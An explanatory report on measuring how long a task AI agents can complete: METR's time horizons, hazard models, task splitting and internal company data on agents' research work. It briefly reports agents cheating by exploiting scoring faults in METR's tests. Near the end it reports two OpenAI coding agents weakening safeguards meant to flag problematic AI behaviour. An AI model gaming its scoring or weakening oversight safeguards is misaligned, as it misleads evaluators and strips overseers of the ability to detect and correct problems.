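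Better accuracy on each step has a similar effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps at which an agent's success rate falls to $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, $H$ is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between models with these accuracies, although each can finish tasks about ten times as long as the one before.

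*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model, for each move. Each prompt contained only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those tended to come from faulty reasoning.

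If the model is right with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins by $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy and $k = 3$, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, so MAKER should solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. It did solve the puzzle without an error.

Agreement between answers took the place of an outside check on the moves. This works only if the model is more likely to be right than to make any particular mistake, and if its mistakes are mostly independent. The mistakes were mostly independent here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. But a hundred copies of a model asked to price a new product could easily agree on the same bad price. Meyerson and colleagues had also told the model the winning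 strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They leave open how a system could find a good way to split up a task for itself.

### The half-life of an agent

Few real tasks consist of identical steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to minutes of human working time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has got. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

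$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, an agent's 80% time horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. If so, checking each subtask would help a great deal.

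People's results didn't fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it.) The slower decline may be because people are better at repairing mistakes, but pooling people of different abilities would also make the success rate fall slowly.

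By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1. Estimates of $\kappa$ were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours, changing $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on a 100-hour task from 0.1% to about 6%. It also cuts the length of task the agent can do with 99% reliability from about nine minutes to about 30 seconds.

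However, agents can produce a curve of this shape even if their hazard never falls during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but the half-life is 1 hour for half the tasks at each length and 16 hours for the other half. The average success rate is then 45% on 4-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 45% success rate at 4 hours would imply only 4% at 16. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's are compatible with a rising hazard as well as a constant one, no matter how precisely we measure them.

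Tasks of similar length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

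Zhao uses such repeated runs to test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should be as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed, even if some tasks are harder than others. For the strongest models, two successes were typically as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. But the result for newer models depends on how METR obtained the human times, and the test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also notes that a longer task may be harder for an agent than its human time suggests. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

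*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard part. The success rate is then

$$\frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

where $n_M$ measures the model's ability and $n_T$ grows in proportion to the task's length. The formula gives 9% for a task ten times as long as the agent's horizon. It fits METR's data about as well as the half-life does, and Ord replied that the half-life was only ever a first approximation.

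This disagreement affects how much splitting a task helps. If agents fail through many small slips, checking each part can keep a long project from failing. If they fail on the hardest part, a check will reveal the failure sooner, but the agent still can't do that part.

### Why chains break early

Sinha and colleagues tested whether agents make more mistakes as they go, using a task with no hard parts. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best of those tested this way, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

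The models' accuracy at each turn also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, even though adding the new number properly to a wrong total counted as correct. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Deleting the earlier history helped the other models.

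The best reasoning models could also go much further in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on such a simple task is necessary for real long projects but not sufficient. Still, their results suggest that splitting a task has a second advantage, since a new agent with a short, correct briefing doesn't see its predecessor's mistakes. In a real project, the briefing would also have to pass on what the earlier agent had learned.

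*R-HORIZON* (2025) used harder steps, chaining competition mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number needed in the next. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME but only 24.6% of chains of five. Multiplying the single-problem rate by itself five times would give about 51%, roughly twice the actual rate. Models rarely went back to check an earlier problem, and they often used so much of their reasoning on some problems that they had too little left for others. A developer who only knows how well an agent does each part may therefore overestimate how well it will do the whole task.

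### Training on chains of short tasks

The same researchers then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on single problems or on chains. These are its success rates in per cent:

| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of two | MATH500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 57.9 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| Chains of two | 65.4 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 50.6 |

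Training on single problems made the model better at single problems but not at chains of problems. Training on chains of four made it much better at chains of eight. Skill carried over to longer tasks, but only after training on tasks that required the model to work through several problems in a row.

*h1* also built chains from short problems and lengthened them as training went on. Training on chains of primary-school arithmetic problems multiplied accuracy on harder mathematics benchmarks by up to 2.06. Neither project needed new long tasks, because a program can join existing problems and still check the final answer immediately.

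The workflow experiments described earlier fit this pattern. A small model that had mastered four-step tasks failed every sixteen-step one. According to *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, the same model completed 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks when it trained on tasks of that length. The researchers didn't test whether larger models would transfer better from short tasks.

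These results weaken premise 1 of the bottleneck argument, that skill at long tasks needs feedback from long tasks, since manufactured chains can replace some of that feedback. But the chains contain only one kind of long-range dependence, in which each problem needs the previous answer. Somebody else has already chosen the problems and their order, so the agent never has to notice that it is working on the wrong problem.

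### Large projects made of smaller ones

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that most long software projects already resemble sequences, or even collections, of shorter tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little more easily, though its parts still affect each other. Teams routinely divide a month's work using a design document and a list of tickets, and a project that needs years of labour nearly always has milestones that different people can work on in parallel. Cotra sees most of these multi-year projects as collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

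If every long task could be split into shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others doing it. Cotra, who had just revised a forecast of agents' abilities upwards, doubts that this will fully work. People on a team benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole project that isn't written in the tickets, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might take two months. Agents do have one advantage, which is that they are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than a human team would.

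METR, where Cotra works, doesn't count such a bundle as one long task if the pieces are independent. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand agents can't work on all these problems at once, because nobody knows what the later ones are until the earlier ones are solved.

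Cotra and METR can both be right, because METR's definition doesn't settle how many of the projects that take people months count as long tasks, and Cotra says few software projects do. Cotra's candidate for a genuine year-long task is a mathematician's year stuck on one conjecture. Software teams can also check quickly whether a division of labour is working by combining the parts every night and running the tests, so an agent that divides the work badly may find out the next morning. If the parts are combined only at the end, the agent that divided the work gets feedback as rarely as if it had done the whole project alone.

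### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large number of agents to work on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

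OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that breakdown is impossible and others that it happens. Staff also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them.

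The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a program check each step.

Solving the problem took about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. The total is about 1,300 times the earlier estimate for a month-long project, so the example laboratory's training budget of $10^{13}$ tokens would cover only 77 such efforts. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that all the problems OpenAI tried that week would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. OpenAI doesn't describe the model's training tasks, but no laboratory could have trained it on thousands of problems this large, so its skill must have come largely from smaller ones.

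The Lean check made it safe to use so many agents. Almost all of them could pursue ideas that led nowhere, because one valid proof was enough and a program could verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original question. Mathematics also suits splitting a task among agents, because a proved intermediate result stays true whatever the other agents do.

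The check didn't guide the agents' search. OpenAI says the translation into Lean came after the discovery, and until then the agents relied on their own judgment, the Euler result, decisions by staff and the work of earlier mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to build a breakdown from infinitely many well-behaved layers. The remaining problem was to do this with a smooth outside force. People had therefore already worked out much of how to divide the problem.

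OpenAI also began after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. The rumour was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been using OpenAI's tools among others. Credit is disputed, and OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before its release. Willison suggests that just knowing a solution exists may be enough to make a laboratory spend millions looking for one. A company considering a new kind of product rarely gets such a hint.

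### When only the whole can be judged

Suppose an education ministry asks 10,000 agents to design a new school science course. The agents could write lessons, experiments and exam questions in parallel, and other agents could check each one for accuracy and safety. But someone first has to decide what to leave out and whether to organise the course by subject or around questions such as why the climate changes, because those choices determine what the parts are. Even if every lesson passes its check, the course could still leave pupils bored or unable to connect one topic with another.

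The ministry could have the agents vote, but that would only show which plan the models rate highest. Quizzes would give some feedback within weeks, but they mostly test whether pupils learned a lesson and are little help in judging whether the lesson belonged in the course. Finding out how well a course works would take several years of teaching. Ten thousand agents might write ten thousand complete courses in a week, but the ministry could perhaps find enough schools to try only four.

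## How long a task AI agents can complete in tests

Some work, such as a school course, takes years to show results, which is too slow for comparing new AI models every few months. METR built its time-horizon measure from tasks that a program can score as soon as the agent finishes. The measure therefore tracks agents on work where feedback is easiest to get, and until November 2026 it left out work that only people can judge.

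### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed comparing AI models by how long humans take to do the tasks the models can complete. This scale runs from seconds to days, so it covers both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. An ordinary benchmark can't usefully compare the two, because a test that challenges one is too hard or too easy for the other.

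To measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and a typical task gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. They start with no background in the project, so the figures are closer to the time a new hire would need, and METR thinks they overstate the time for someone familiar with the project.

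Next, an agent attempts every task six times, up to a limit on tokens and running time. Programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon is one hour. Its odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, halve each time task length doubles, so the curve predicts 20% success at four hours and about 6% at sixteen.

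The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. As METR (2026) points out, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails. Better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the agent does them as well as before. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

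A time horizon also depends on the agent's token limit, because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, however able it is. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, but "enough" is hard to define when agents keep completing a few more tasks as they are given more. Part of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from letting agents work longer. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 survey by METR researcher Tom Cunningham of ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending.

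### A new set of tasks and a faster trend

METR published its first results in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months across models released since 2019. The paper suggested that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It also acknowledged that they couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled office work, such as a remote assistant's job, so it was unclear what the trend meant for the economy.

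In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then tested 14 models again. Some of the 50% horizons changed a good deal:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
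| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The trend got steeper because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at seven months, partly because METR had to keep its old estimates for the earliest models. METR concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore change the measured rate of progress by about a fifth, which matters when judging claims that the trend has sped up or slowed down.

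### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from most of a working day to more than a working week.

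The tests were running out of tasks that the best agents could not complete. When an agent completes nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few long tasks, and METR had the least reliable measurements of how long those take people. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Statistical choices also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

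In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If feedback becomes scarce on long tasks, the effects should appear first at the lengths that METR could no longer measure well.

### Hours as a measure of difficulty

METR publishes the results of individual runs, so other researchers can redo the analysis. Zhao counted about 24,000 runs for the second collection. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, relating difficulty to human time.

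The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly any harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on tasks it hadn't been fitted to, its average predictions beat those of the straight line on all 12 measures.

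This mostly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which included GPT-4 by METR's figures. A doubling time measured from 2023 therefore starts in the range where horizons in minutes are least meaningful, which is a reason to be wary of comparing it with one that starts earlier or later.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled plot matched METR's chart almost exactly. So the steady rise looks solid, but the estimates in hours are less certain.

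For longer tasks, the curve of difficulty against task length could flatten again or steepen, and we can't predict which from the straight line on METR's chart. Nobody has shown that month-long tasks are harder than week-long ones by as much as the existing curve implies. If most month-long projects are bundles of shorter ones, as Cotra argues about software, the curve might flatten, and time horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in the agents. If success depends on month-long feedback that no agent has trained on, the curve might steepen, and the same improvement would add far fewer hours.

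Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs were independent and had the chances of success that METR fitted, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Running an agent six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks. More runs are easy to add, but they can't make up for the shortage of long tasks.

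### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact and ignores failed attempts. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR would call it a two-hour task, though a typical engineer might need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final figures. Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

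The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it changes the date at which agents reach a given task length by about five months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. METR would then be underestimating both the latest agents' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

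Knowing the past growth rate reliably isn't enough to predict future growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable statistical models to the second collection of tasks. All four fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts were very different. The existing data therefore fit both a slowdown at longer tasks and a speed-up in growth.

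### A working week

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier collections, and more open-ended work.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eight times METR's December 2025 figure for Claude Opus 4.5, or three doublings in eleven months. That agrees with the reported rate, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Forty hours is also at the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January.

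METR had already reported doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between them, so it isn't good evidence that progress has changed speed. It does show that growth continued past the task lengths at which the old tests had stopped working. The strongest version of the bottleneck argument implies a ceiling at some task length. If checkable tasks have such a ceiling, it is above a week.

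The dates don't support the weaker version, a slowdown, either, but a proper test would need the cost of each doubling, which nobody has published. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length grows tenfold a year. More computing power and better algorithms, described earlier, together gave a 10.7-fold gain a year. A laboratory whose training attempts lengthened at the same rate as its agents' time horizons could therefore have run about as many attempts each year as the year before. Attempts may not have become scarcer yet, in which case steady growth doesn't show how scarcity would affect agents' progress.

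The laboratories may also have trained their agents mostly on tasks much shorter than a week. If so, at least for software, the result counts against premise 1, that skill at long tasks needs feedback from long tasks. METR's measurements can't settle this because they don't cover how the agents learned.

### Designing an evaluation and judging an argument

The November update also included tasks that require judgment, chosen because similar judgment would matter in automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is close to the METR researchers' own job, and the researchers scored the results. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, resist cheating, and be hard enough to distinguish the next models from the current ones.

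Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Counting useful designs doesn't separate a design that needed one more revision from a hopeless one, and the count depends on how strict the staff were. An agent could also improve for several generations before any of its designs became good enough to use, so the result doesn't show that the time horizon for this kind of work is zero.

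In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result helps separate poor judgment from difficulty with long tasks. Designing an evaluation may take a researcher weeks, so an agent could fail at it because of its length alone. Judging one argument takes far less time than the week-long software tasks that the best agents can now finish, so length is unlikely to be the main obstacle there.

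Slow feedback doesn't obviously explain this either. A philosopher can say what is wrong with an argument the same afternoon, but another may disagree, and waiting a year won't settle who is right. Training is difficult because no program can provide a reward that developers trust. This supports a version of the gap prediction based on unclear feedback. It offers less support for the arithmetic about waiting times and the number of attempts, which would apply to a year-long business plan but not to a two-page argument.

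Newsroom America gives no figures for the shortfall. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread through society slowly, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and that a fuller understanding would take much more research. Faisal reports that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

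Earlier METR studies had found a related weakness within software, where the agents are strongest. In the original 2025 work, agents did worse on messier tasks, which had more of the complications of ordinary work. In a follow-up, they did substantially worse when people assessed the whole result than when a program scored it. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the fixes that recent agents had written for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, even though the fixes passed the tests.

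A change like that can have a large effect on a time horizon. Suppose reviewers reject half of an agent's passing work at every task length. Even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time, and one that passed 90% of them would succeed 45% of the time. The second agent would have no 50% time horizon under the stricter standard, however long its horizon on the tests. Rejection rates probably vary with task length, so the real effect could be smaller or larger, but a fixed discount can't convert a time horizon measured by automatic tests into one measured by reviewers.

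These studies compare two ways of judging the same work, so a difference between fields such as philosophy and programming can't explain their results. The results are consistent with the idea that training improves what the reward measures. Rewarding an agent for passing tests doesn't encourage it to write code that the next programmer can easily read, so some other part of its training would have to.

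But the comparison with human programmers isn't entirely fair, because a person whose fix is rejected usually gets comments from the reviewer and tries again. METR cautions that its result applies to agents without further human feedback or better prompting. An agent might fix many of the faults after one round of comments, so users could correct its weakness with little effort even if it was hard to remove by training.

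### A gap that grows or only persists

Epoch AI also found evidence for the gap when it studied whether AI progress had recently accelerated. Three of its measures showed an acceleration, and they mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A fourth, which tested AI on machine-learning tasks without outside tools, showed none, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare it with. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

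That pattern is consistent with a growing gap, but the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. METR's earlier study of other fields is evidence against one, because it found similar exponential trends in several of them, although the absolute time horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

These differences become a lasting limit only if agents' horizons also grow more slowly in the weaker fields. If an agent's horizon in one field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it would reach today's software level in two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, but in more than six and a half years if it doubled every year.

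The judgment tasks in the November update don't show which of these cases is right, because one round of results can't establish a trend. METR would have to give similar tasks to several generations of models and keep the human scoring equally strict each time. The time a task takes people may also be the wrong scale for the results. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found it a poor predictor of AI success at understanding video and across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. If a judgment that takes a person ten minutes can be harder for an agent than one that takes ten hours, researchers will need another measure of progress.

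### Other reasons for weak judgment

Agents might design poor evaluations because feedback is scarce, but also because they don't know enough about METR. Its researchers know which earlier evaluations failed, which abilities the laboratories are worried about, and what would convince their colleagues. A capable outsider without that knowledge might also fail to design an evaluation METR could use. If missing knowledge is the problem, agents should improve a great deal when they can read METR's old proposals and the arguments about them. This doesn't explain much about the philosophical arguments, since most of what a reader needs to judge an argument should be on the page or in the literature that models have already read.

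The laboratories may also have put more effort into programming and mathematics, which they have explicitly tried to improve. A few years of the same effort might improve research judgment as much. But this explanation is hard to separate from a shortage of feedback, because easy checking helped make programming and mathematics attractive targets.

Human scoring can be inconsistent, and it can favor people. Two METR researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, and if they disagree often, some apparent failures depend on who judged the work. Such disagreements could explain why an agent falls somewhat short of people, but they are a less convincing explanation if METR's researchers agreed that none of the evaluation designs was useful. In philosophy, people have an advantage if the scoring standard comes from other people with similar training.

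A training experiment could test the feedback explanation more directly. A developer could pay experts to grade several thousand proposed evaluations, then train an agent on the grades. If the agent's new designs then satisfied experts who had taken no part in the training, a lack of reliable feedback had probably been limiting the agent, and paying for more feedback could fix much of the problem. If the agent had only learned what its graders liked, its designs would do poorly with other experts.

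Even experts who grade an evaluation are making an early guess about whether it will be useful, because that depends partly on future models. In March 2025, METR's collection of tasks looked like a durable way to measure agents, but fourteen months later METR was warning readers not to trust the highest results from those tasks.

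## How agents do on real work

The tasks in METR's tests are self-contained. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that most human projects lasting months involve other people, but that none of its tasks had an agent talk to anyone. An engineer at work may get a one-line request, find that the data it mentions has moved, and have to ask a colleague where it went. AI companies can see how agents cope with requests like this because their own researchers now give agents tasks all day.

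### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers sessions from January to July in which the company's researchers used coding agents. A classifier agent looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and decided whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorted the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed.

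Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes probably removes many that call for judgment. Advice about which experiment to run next may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong, whereas a repaired program leaves working code. But researchers seldom asked for such advice, since high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

Success rates generally rose over those months, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

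In November, OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

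OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these figures don't continue the September series. It also used a stricter standard than most employers do. A task doesn't count as an unassisted success if the agent asks where the data went, even if it then finishes the job perfectly.

Success varied even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower rate as a weakness in core software engineering.

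Scarce feedback doesn't explain this difference very well. A developer can usually find out within hours whether serving code runs, gives the right output and is fast enough, so writing it should be one of the easier skills to train. A more likely explanation is that the code has to fit OpenAI's own hardware and a large body of internal software that a model may have little information about. The two kinds of work may also differ in length and difficulty.

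Researchers had complaints that a success rate doesn't capture. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", large amounts of poor-quality work. They said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent can also do damage while completing a task. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

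Yet the median researcher in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. An agent with a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task saves 83 minutes of work on average, so delegating saves time overall if writing the request and checking the result take less than that. Noticing an obvious crash takes a minute, but catching a plausible but faulty analysis could take all afternoon, which is presumably why researchers mind slop so much.

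### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Forecasts based on benchmarks had led people to expect much more than this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these forecasts with the companies' internal data and argued that the forecasts overstate what agents can do on real research by a factor of tens or more.

Naam used 80% time horizons. For real work, the figures came from OpenAI's November study and from Google's data on its Gemini 4 Argon model. For benchmarks, Naam took scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, and converted them into the time horizons that METR would be expected to measure. Naam also included *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. The ratios of the benchmark or forecast horizon to the internal one were:

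| Compared with internal data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's agents with the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which use the same model on both sides.

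In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The company said that people remained involved even as agents took over some parts of the work.

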